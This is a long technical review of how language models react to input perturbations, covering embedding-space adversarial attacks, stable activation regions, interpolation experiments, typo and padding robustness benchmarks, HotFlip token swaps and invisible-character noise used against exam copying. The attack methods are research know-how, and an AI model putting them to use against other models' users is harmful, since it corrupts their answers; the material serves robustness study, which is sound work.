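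The search also succeeded from random starting vectors in both ModernBERT and Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama, nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates moved by less than 0.02, so the length of the whole move was below about 0.9. Here, though, the closest tokens changed to unrelated ones. A random starting vector may be almost equally far from many tokens, so a very short move could change which one is closest.

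Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, put an explicit limit on the perturbation. They used projected gradient descent, which cuts every coordinate back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ after each step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla L),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

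The prompt contains three mathematics test scores, 91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan, and the question of who did best. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct normally answers Marko. With the perturbed embeddings, it wrote "Milan got the best result", which is coherent but wrong.

The paper describes the perturbation as small but doesn't give the value of $\epsilon$. An embedding in this model has 1,536 entries, so a limit of 0.01 per entry lets each token's embedding move by up to 0.39, and a limit of 0.1 by up to 3.9. The paper reports only this example and no success rate. The target was easy because Milan's name was already in the prompt and the target sentence closely resembles the model's normal answer.

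### What the bit count leaves open

Counting bits explains the linear growth with the number of positions and most of the difference between embeddings and tokens, but not why the resistance is about 20. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with $\chi = 1$ as an upper limit, since $dp$ bits can't specify more than $dp/\log_2 V$ arbitrary tokens. They optimised one vector per text for up to 5,000 steps and recorded the longest text that the model predicted with 99% accuracy under teacher forcing.

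| Model | Embedding size | Upper limit in tokens | Random words, in tokens | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 139 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 316 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 792 | 5 |

The Pythia result is close to Fort's, although the two experiments used different accuracy thresholds and search times. The Llama models needed far fewer input bits, so a resistance of 16 to 25 does not hold for all language models.

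The number of tokens that one vector can make a model reproduce also depends on the model's depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. With the same embedding size, one vector could make it reproduce 119 tokens with one layer and 625 with eight, compared with 774 with all 36. Changing the search method can also raise the number. In SmolLM2-1.7B, restricting the search to 256 directions, chosen separately for each text, raised it from 335 to 957. A model's measured resistance therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the model itself.

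A long target also has no single most sensitive direction. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text from different random starting points and found that almost no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.8. In every case they examined, the model made errors somewhere on the straight line between two working vectors.

The bit count also doesn't account for distance. If the 16-bit values of each coordinate were evenly spaced, limiting the coordinate to a thousandth of its range would leave it about 6 bits. In the worked example with 1,024 coordinates, the formula would still predict control over about 20 tokens. But a perturbation too short to reach the nearest flip can't change any tokens. Measuring $\kappa$ under a series of length limits, each stated as a fraction of the distance between tokens, would show where the law stops holding.

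## Testing for a threshold between two inputs

As an experimenter moves a vector from one input towards another, the output may change steadily, or it may stay almost the same over a long distance and then change abruptly. Researchers call a stretch of inputs with nearly constant output a plateau, and the narrow stretch between two plateaus, where the output changes fast, a plateau boundary. If a model has plateaus, the same small perturbation can have little effect in the middle of one but change the answer near its edge, a difference that measuring the slope at a single point would miss.

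### The interpolation procedure

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, look for boundaries by interpolating between two prompts. In the simplest case the prompts differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". The procedure has four steps:

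1. Run both prompts and save the residual-stream vector at the last position after the first layer. Call the two vectors $A$ and $B$.
2. Choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and calculate the mixture $X(\alpha) = A + \alpha(B - A)$.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace $A$ with the mixture and let the remaining layers work as usual. This kind of replacement is called activation patching.
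4. Record the vector $F(X)$ that comes out of the last layer, and repeat for many values of $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues used 50.

The result is a curve of relative output distance:

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\lVert F(X(\alpha)) - F(A) \rVert}{\lVert F(B) - F(A) \rVert}$$

The curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If the output changes steadily, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. Suppose instead it reaches only 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.4$, climbs to 0.95 by $\alpha = 0.6$, and then rises slowly to 1. The average slope is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the middle and 0.125 on either side. The maximum slope is a simple measure of how sharp a boundary is.

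Every curve of the ratio ends at 1, so a pair of prompts with almost identical outputs can produce the same curve as a pair with very different outputs. The ratio also measures distance only from the first output, so a flat stretch near $B$ could mean that the output has settled or that it is still changing but staying equally far from the first output. Plotting the distance from $F(B)$ as well would distinguish these cases.

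A straight path also turns unevenly, but this is a smaller problem. For two vectors of equal length at a right angle, the uneven turning alone would give a maximum slope of about 1.3, so it can't account for a slope of 4.5.

### How softmax creates a false threshold

The choice of output measure matters more. For example, the logit of "quiet" minus the logit of "a" might fall in a straight line from 10 to −10, while all other tokens have negligible probability.

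| $\alpha$ | Logit difference | Probability of "quiet" | KL divergence from the start | Greedy token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.995% | 0 | quiet |
| 0.25 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.006 | quiet |
| 0.4 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | quiet |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | tie |
| 0.6 | −2 | 12% | 2.1 | a |
| 0.75 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.0 | a |
| 1 | −10 | 0.005% | 10 | a |

The logits have no threshold, yet the probability follows an S-curve with a maximum slope of 5, steeper than the 4.5 of the real threshold described above. The KL divergence is flat at first and then climbs steadily. The greedy text changes abruptly at the tie, as it does on any path where the top two tokens swap rank.

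The false threshold becomes sharper as the model's predictions become more confident. If the logit difference ran only from 1 to −1, the probability would fall from 73% to 27% in nearly a straight line. Comparing probabilities could therefore make a larger model appear to have sharper boundaries simply because its predictions are more confident.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found this artefact in a real model. When the researchers moved the vector in a straight line just before the output matrix, where no layers remain to create a plateau, the KL divergence still followed a step-like curve, so they relied on the distance between final-layer vectors. This distance rose linearly before the jump, at a rate that varied from path to path, so a "plateau" is often a gentle slope.

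An experimenter should measure the response before softmax, using the final vectors or the logit difference between two fixed tokens. Interpolating at the last layer is a useful control for any other measure. If the curve is S-shaped there, the measure creates at least part of the threshold.

### Stable regions in Qwen2 and OLMo

Janiak and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B on three dissimilar pairs of prompts, including the "very" and "in" pair, and three similar ones. One similar pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". The dissimilar pairs gave curves that were flat at both ends with a sharp jump between, while the similar pairs gave nearly straight lines. For the dissimilar pairs, the logit difference between the two prompts' top tokens followed a curve similar to that of the vector distance, so softmax did not cause the jumps.

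Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", their term for plateaus in the space of activations, and that similar prompts probably share one. The jumps are good evidence of separate regions, but a straight line is weaker evidence of a shared region, because models with random weights also give nearly straight lines and have no stable regions. To show that "mist" and "dust" share a region, an experimenter would also have to show that the undivided distance between their outputs is small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, which Janiak and colleagues suggest is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

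For a broader test, they drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They ran them through Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and through OLMo, another family of open models, with 1 and 7 billion. The median curve was sharper in larger models. Depth could explain part of this, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, but not any difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28.

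Training had a similar effect. Curves from randomly initialised OLMo models were close to straight and sharpened as the models processed more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

The procedure replaces only the vector at the last position. When the passages are unrelated, the model at $\alpha = 1$ therefore combines the last vector of the second passage with the first nine tokens of the first. The flat stretch near $\alpha = 1$ surrounds this combination, which occurs in neither passage.

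Janiak and colleagues also sorted pairs in Qwen2-0.5B by maximum slope, and they present the result as evidence that regions follow meaning. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and pairs above 10 had different ones. But one of the low-slope pairs ends in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except "the". After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still represents mainly the last token. The sorted pairs therefore show that the last token matters, while the evidence about meaning comes from the six handwritten pairs.

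### Maps of the regions

A path shows the regions along only one line. To draw a map, Janiak and colleagues took activations $A$, $B$ and $C$ from three prompts and calculated the output at many points on the plane through them:

$$X = A + \alpha(B - A) + \beta(C - P)$$

Here $P$ is the point closest to $C$ on the line through $A$ and $B$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map also covers some of the area outside the triangle. Each point's mixture of red, green and blue shows how close its output is to the outputs for $A$, $B$ and $C$.

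Before training, the map of OLMo-7B was a smooth blend of colours. Over 2.75 trillion training tokens, patches of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed. In some maps, a region may have split in two during training. A region whose output resembled none of the three references would appear dark, so the map could show that a fourth region exists but not what the model predicts there. The map is also a flat slice through a 4,096-dimensional space, so it gives little information about a region's full size.

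Janiak and colleagues argue that the regions are much larger than polytopes, the small cells of input space within which none of the network's neurons switches on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer switched between the two ends of a path, although the path typically crossed only one region boundary. This comparison doesn't show where on the path they switched. If most of them switched at the boundary, we could infer little from the count about how many cells lie inside a plateau.

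Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as "a notable exception". They don't say which Gemma model they tested or what its curves looked like. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, so the exception doesn't apply to the whole Gemma family. Unlike the earlier experiments, the later ones rotated the vectors and measured the response at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer is known to behave atypically. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer, which could have hidden a plateau in Gemma.

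### How the layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the plateau in GPT-2 Large formed gradually over the model's 36 layers. Each layer made the ends a little flatter and the jump a little steeper, and earlier layers had a stronger effect than later ones.

A simple calculation shows how small effects can add up in this way. Let $s$ be the position between two outputs, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose every layer changes it to

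$$g(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

This is a gentle S-curve with a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. By then it is almost at the first output, while a point that started at 0.6 is almost at the second. The five layers together have a slope of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, at the midpoint. Real layers are far more complicated, but the example shows that a sharp boundary doesn't require a sharp threshold in any one layer.

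To find which part of the layer was responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze either the attention parts or the feed-forward parts by replacing each part's output with its average over the whole path. Freezing attention had little effect on the curve, but freezing the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus completely. Attention could have been responsible in principle, because raising an attention score that is already far above the others hardly changes the output of attention's own softmax.

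Normalisation was another possible cause, because the stream vectors became shorter near the boundary, which makes them easier to turn. However, a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, only slightly less sharp. Its developers made this version by replacing LayerNorm in the ordinary model with a linear operation and training the model further. A model can therefore have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in models that use it.

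The feed-forward parts were also most sensitive at the boundary. Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated the Jacobian of each feed-forward part at every step of the path, and its Frobenius norm peaked where the output changed fastest. The peaks were narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers had already moved most points on the path away from the boundary. More neurons also switched state per unit of distance near the boundary than elsewhere. This rise did not occur on a path without plateaus.

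These experiments tested example pairs of prompts on one older model. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, and also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers.

### Why models might have plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly. Each active concept adds a little noise to the others, and the model has to correct this noise before it builds up over many layers. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that only about 100 of roughly 20,000 concepts are active at once. A random perturbation adds a small amount to many inactive concepts, and the model can remove these amounts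 if each stays below a threshold.

One experiment in GPT-2 small compared real activations with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The KL divergence barely changed until a real activation had turned about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when the starting vector was random. KL divergence can produce a flat start by itself, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* measured the distance between final vectors and also found the flattest plateaus around real activations.

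A simpler explanation doesn't involve superposition. A model that predicts text well has to give similar outputs for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways. For example, putting different worked examples before the same exam question slightly changes the vectors but not the correct answer. Training rewards stability around such vectors but not around random ones, which don't occur in training. This explains why a model would learn plateaus but not how its layers produce them, so both explanations could be true.

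A more specific test is whether the model protects itself against some perturbations more than others. If it corrects errors concept by concept, it should respond more to a perturbation along one concept's direction than to an equally long mixture of two. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* tests this by fitting the response to

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\, \lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^p\right)$$

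where $v$ is the perturbation, $f_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it, and $F$ turns the sum into a response. If $p = 2$, an even mixture of two directions ends the plateau at the same size as either direction alone, once their sensitivities are equalised. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be longer.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean fitted $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
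|---|---|---|
| Concepts, such as gender or wealth | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The concept directions, which came from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", also gave values of $p$ above 2 in the five other models. The difference from 2 is small. At $p = 2.42$, an even mixture has to be only about 6% longer than a single direction to end the plateau. The researchers argue that the true value of $p$ is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's concepts. In a toy network with known concepts, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to a mixture 12% to 15% longer. It fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

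They also acknowledge that the plateaus might not come from error correction. Real activations may lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, and the layers may move nearby points back onto it. That would produce plateaus even if the layers didn't treat any concept's direction as special, but it wouldn't explain why $p$ is higher for concept directions.

### Real and synthetic activations

Plateaus would be weak evidence of what a model has learned if they formed around any vector with ordinary statistics. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* compared real activations with random vectors and with two kinds of synthetic activation, both built from directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The first kind matched how often each direction is active in real text, and the second also matched the angles between directions.

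From each type of starting point, the researchers made 1,000 perturbations towards random activations and recorded when the distance between final-layer vectors passed 20. Real activations stayed below this limit the longest. The synthetic activations with copied angles passed it at about the same point as random vectors, and the other synthetic activations passed it soonest. The paper describes the synthetic plateaus as "less pronounced" in its abstract but as nonexistent in another passage. "Less pronounced" fits the evidence better, because the point where the distance passes 20 doesn't show whether there was a short plateau before it.

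In the same paper, the jump between two real activations was steepest, on average, 52% of the way along the path, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. An average near the middle is unsurprising, because both ends are real activations. When the target was a random vector instead, the average was 65%. The output therefore stayed close to the real activation's output for longer, as expected if only that end had a strong plateau.

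Finlayson and colleagues found a different contrast between real and synthetic activations. They moved activations around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. The output changed slowly around both real activations and synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. On circles that passed through two activations, a barrier where the output changed quickly separated real pairs, but synthetic pairs generally shared one region of slow change. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 across the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

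This complicates the claim that synthetic activations lack plateaus. In these newer models, a synthetic activation can have a stable neighbourhood, but the model doesn't separate it from other synthetic activations. The two papers' results also aren't directly comparable, because a fixed limit on distance shows how much the output changes in total, while speed around a circle shows only whether the output changes more slowly at some points on the circle than at others.

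Finlayson and colleagues also see evidence of error correction in the vectors' lengths. Real activations usually grow as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. After several more layers, the synthetic vectors begin to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones, which suggests that the model has moved them to a more normal region. Growth rates alone can't show whether the model has recovered any meaningful content.

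They also found that, along a direction from English to Chinese in Llama, the most likely next token was in English in the first low-speed region and in Chinese in the second. They suggest that such regions help a model stay coherent after large changes to its activations. The barrier measurements don't test this, because they compare vectors, not generated text.

### Words between "apples" and "bananas"

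If a model had only an "apples" plateau and a "bananas" plateau, with a narrow boundary between them, it should respond to almost every mixture of the two words as it would to one of them alone. Marro and colleagues found smoother changes, both in their mixtures of "apples" and "bananas" and with other words. The model always treated mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" as animals, but whether it said they meow depended on the proportions.

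The two sets of results may still be compatible, because "apples" and "bananas" are similar words and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight lines for similar prompts. The experiments also changed different vectors. Marro and colleagues mixed input embeddings in the middle of a question, so the fruit could affect the answer only through attention from later positions. Janiak and colleagues changed the last position after the first layer.

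Marro and colleagues conclude from the answer "green", which Llama 3 gave for the colour of a half-and-half mixture, that the models know of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But the same answer can arise without any such knowledge. Suppose the logits for the three colours change in straight lines:

| Input | Red | Green | Yellow | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
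| apples | 3 | 2 | 0 | red |
| half and half | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | green |
| bananas | 0 | 2 | 3 | yellow |

"Green" is the second most likely answer at both ends, and it becomes the most likely between one third and two thirds of the way along because each of the other two colours loses support toward one end. This doesn't require the model to have a concept of an intermediate fruit. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the mixed word, the likely answers were all related to apples or bananas, which also gives no sign of a third fruit. Another limit of relative distance is that the distance from the "apples" output can rise smoothly to 1 even when a third answer is the most likely in the middle.

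A wider test of smoothness used 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether apples or bananas can be eaten raw. It interpolated between the two objects in 40 steps, then divided the steepest slope of the answer's score by the score's total range. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had sharper changes than the other models. This measure can be unreliable when both objects have the same answer, because the score then hardly changes along the path, and dividing by a very small range can make a minor fluctuation look like a steep slope.

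The question also affects whether a path has a threshold. Llama 3 answered "yes" for every mixture of "apples" and "bananas" when asked whether they were a fruit, but its answer changed along the path when asked whether they were red. An experimenter who finds no threshold between two embeddings with one prompt may still find one with another.

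## Testing single-character and single-token edits of the text

Unlike interpolation, which moves an embedding gradually, a one-character edit may replace the embedding with a different one, split a word into several tokens, or add a token without changing the rest of the prompt.

### What one edit does to the tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer first cuts a text into runs of letters, digits, spaces or other symbols, attaching a single space to the run that follows. It then merges characters into tokens, but only within a run. If "Are apples red?" has two spaces before "apples", the extra space becomes a separate token, and the prompt grows from four tokens to five. An invisible character inside "apples", such as a zero-width space copied from a web page, splits the word into two runs of letters with a symbol between them. The word then takes at least three tokens, although it looks the same on the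 screen.

The table compares these edits with Kaplan and colleagues' typos in "development" and with a slip that produces another real word.

| One-character edit | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| "development" loses its "p" | 1 | 3 |
| "development" gains an "f" | 1 | 4 |
| A second space before "apples" | 1 | 2 |
| An invisible character inside "apples" | 1 | at least 3 |
| "of" becomes "off" | 1 | 1 |

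All five edits have a character distance of 1, but they change the embeddings in different ways. Adding a second space keeps the embedding of " apples", inserts a new one before it and moves the later tokens by one position. "Off" replaces one embedding and moves no tokens. The typos in "development" replace one embedding with three or four unrelated ones, so there is no single pair of vectors to subtract.

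Inserting more characters can do less harm. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted the letter "A" after every character of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two characters each time. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with its neighbours into misleading tokens. The anomaly disappeared when they forced the tokenizer to treat every character as its own token.

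Changes in token count also complicate measurements inside the model. If a typo adds two tokens before position 20, that position holds a different word than in the original prompt, so a position-by-position comparison mixes the model's response to the typo with the effect of the shift. Comparing the outputs, or the vectors at the last position, avoids the problem.

### Designing a fair test

An edit rate is hard to interpret without its unit. If each character has a 5% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a 22.6% chance ($1 - 0.95^5$) of containing at least one wrong letter. A 5% character rate therefore damages about as many five-letter words as a 23% word rate. A fair comparison matches the share of words or tokens that each kind of edit changes.

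The edits must also leave the question answerable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. A language model judge found five failures in 2,400 samples of the riskiest edits, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 94% of cases. The failures came from edits to critical words, such as a split inside "greater than".

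A stricter standard gives lower figures. For *perturber*, a software library with 68 kinds of text edit, Tran (2026) asked a judge whether the edited text had the same meaning as the original. The rate was 100% for formatting and padding but 74% for word-level edits such as typos, though these figures come from only six source texts. For a benchmark, the narrower standard is enough to rule out a changed question, but it doesn't ensure that the edited question is as easy to read as the original.

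Every test also needs a second run of the unedited text. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without typos. If the original and edited questions are each run once, 32% of the answers would be right in one run and wrong in the other by chance, and an experimenter who hadn't repeated the original run might attribute the difference to the typos.

Finally, the experimenter should report how many individual answers changed, because mean accuracy hides changes that cancel out. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 68% on a test with 1,000 questions, the number of correct answers falls by 20, but more than 20 answers may have changed.

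| Change after the edit | Questions | Effect on the number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 55 | −55 |
| Wrong to right | 35 | +35 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 10 | 0 |
| No change | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | −20 |

Accuracy drops by only 2 points, but 100 answers, or 10%, changed. The standard error of the difference in accuracy depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. Here it is about $\sqrt{55+35}/1000$, or 0.95 points, so the drop is only about twice its standard error. If the edit had turned 20 right answers wrong and changed no others, the same drop would be much stronger evidence that the edit lowers accuracy.

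### Typos, spaces and padding in 2026 models and benchmarks

Tran's paper previews results from ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The edits changed only the question, not the answer choices, and the model ranked the choices instead of writing an answer.

| Edit | Mean change in accuracy, in points | Equivalent number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic typos | −2.30 | −27 |
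| Repeated letters | −1.88 | −22 |
| Confusable words, such as "off" for "of" | −0.85 | −10 |
| Extra spaces | −0.34 | −4 |

Individual answers changed more often than the small averages suggest. Substituting confusable words changed around fifty answers on each model, or about 4% of the set. If all of those changes affected correctness, a net loss of ten would mean that about thirty answers went from right to wrong and about twenty from wrong to right. In one example, the model correctly chose wind when asked which option is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when the question began "Which off the following". Doubling the spaces in another question changed the answer for an opaque object from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

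Tran picked these examples to illustrate the effect, and the preview doesn't name the models or report a repeat run on the unedited text. With fifty changes, the standard error for one model is about 0.6 points, so an average loss of 0.85 on a single model could easily be chance.

Romanou and colleagues tested larger changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits, they recorded the largest drop from any one edit on each benchmark, then averaged these drops across the benchmarks. The table gives the results in percentage points for five of their eight models. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

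| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These figures reflect more than one typo, because by default the typo edit selects each word, and each character in a selected word, with 50% probability. Taking the most harmful edit in every group raises the figures further. Typos alone can have a much smaller effect. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2 points to them on MMLU.

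Padding is another case where the number of characters changed is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. Adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt leaves every word intact, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy more than twice as much as the worst word-level edit did. It had almost no effect on GPT-5. Combining two edits could lower Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, depending partly on which edit came first.

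Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes may be minor, because two neighbours trading places is enough to change the ranking. They also report rank correlations, which equal 1 if the order stays the same. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94 and two separate swaps give 0.89. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, about the same as two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, a larger reordering.

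To compare the effect of edits with the difficulty of the questions, they split the variance of the results. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under edit $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_i\big(\text{mean}_j\,Y_{ij}\big) + \text{mean}_i\big(\text{Var}_j\,Y_{ij}\big)$$

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second grows when the model answers the same question correctly under some edits and incorrectly under others. A question that the model answers correctly under half of the edits contributes a variance of 0.25, and one with the same result every time contributes 0.

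The second term made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. However, each model answered each version of a question only once, so this term also includes random variation between runs. For the imaginary model that is right 80% of the time whatever the edit, the second term would account for essentially all of the variance. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound.

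With three harmful word-level edits, chain-of-thought reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Increasing the share of edited text

If text edits had a threshold, a model would tolerate them up to a certain rate and then change abruptly. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of edit to 300 passages from Wikipedia at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They measured output divergence, the edit distance between the texts generated from the original and the edited passage, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 0 for identical texts and can't exceed 1. These are the averages for GPT-2:

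| Edit | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled tokens within a window | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Most of the divergence caused by random characters appeared in the first 5%. It rose by 0.11 per percentage point up to 5%, and by only 0.014 per point between 5% and 30%. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, an earlier blog post on GPT-2 small by emilyzfliu, one of the study's co-authors, attributes the jump to the tokenizer, because a few wrong characters are enough to break many words into unfamiliar pieces.

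Much of the jump also comes from measuring the edit rate in characters rather than tokens. As calculated above, editing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. Linear interpolation between the random-token results at 5% and 30% gives a divergence of 0.46 at 23%, not far below the 0.54 for characters. The extra tokens that a misspelt word produces could account for the remaining gap, but the match is too rough to be sure.

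For random token swaps, the post reports smooth curves with no early threshold. It infers that each swapped token adds to the total shift and that the model doesn't correct for any of them. The averages can't support the claim that the model doesn't correct for swaps. If the continuation of each of the 300 passages stayed the same up to some limit and then changed abruptly, and those limits were spread evenly between 0% and 50%, the average would still rise in a straight line. Testing for thresholds requires a separate curve for each passage, with tokens swapped one at a time.

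Neither the study nor the post measures whether the new text makes sense.

Chan and colleagues also compared random swaps with swaps chosen by a method called HotFlip. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the token at a randomly selected position, then estimates how much each replacement would raise the loss:

$$\text{estimated rise} = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L$$

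The method runs the model on the 50 replacements with the highest estimates and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. The control puts random tokens in the same positions.

| GPT-2 | Loss, chosen swaps | Loss, random swaps | Divergence, chosen swaps | Divergence, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The swaps HotFlip chose had the larger average effect on both loss and output divergence in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The higher loss is unsurprising, since HotFlip selects for it and an improbable replacement itself adds to the passage's loss. Output divergence is better evidence because HotFlip didn't optimise it, and the chosen swaps had a modest advantage on that measure.

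The gradient by itself was a weak guide. When the method was limited to the replacement with the highest estimate, the loss at 30% was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random swaps, although the method may also have accepted fewer swaps. The gradient is the slope at the starting point, so it poorly predicts how the loss changes over a step as long as the one between two tokens.

### Reading words buried in noise

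Some models can still read text in which every word is split into pieces. To discourage cheating in online exams, Zhuo and colleagues developed a method that inserts invisible characters after every visible one. A student sees a normal question, but a language model given the copied text receives "the" as six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with both models reasoning before they answer.

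| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 70.6% |

To measure how much of the damage came from splitting words, the researchers gave models the original problems with every letter as a separate token and no noise. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Smaller models lost more, with Qwen3-0.6B dropping from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently put single letters back together, so most of the loss under heavy noise must come from the noise tokens. Noise also did more harm in longer problems. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one invisible character fell from 57.5% to 22.3%.

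Models sometimes write out a clean copy of a noisy problem before solving it. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B did so in 67% of its answers and was right in about half of those, compared with a third of the others. This could be because more readable problems are easier both to copy and to solve. But telling the model to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The instruction also tells the model that the text contains noise, so the copying may not explain all of the improvement.

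The model wrote the clean copies in whole words or parts of words, not letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model recovers the words in its layers before it writes anything. Some attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part, attended mostly to the real characters. This fits their explanation, as does Kaplan and colleagues' finding that early layers rebuild split words, but neither result shows that those heads are responsible for the recovery.

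### One changed token in a long prompt

A token swap should matter less in a long prompt than in a short one, and Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. Take two prompts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the same number of tokens and the same last token, and let $d(\alpha, \beta)$ be the share of positions at which they differ. For a given model $T$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a share $\delta > 0$ such that

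$$d(\alpha, \beta) \le \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad \lVert T(\alpha) - T(\beta) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

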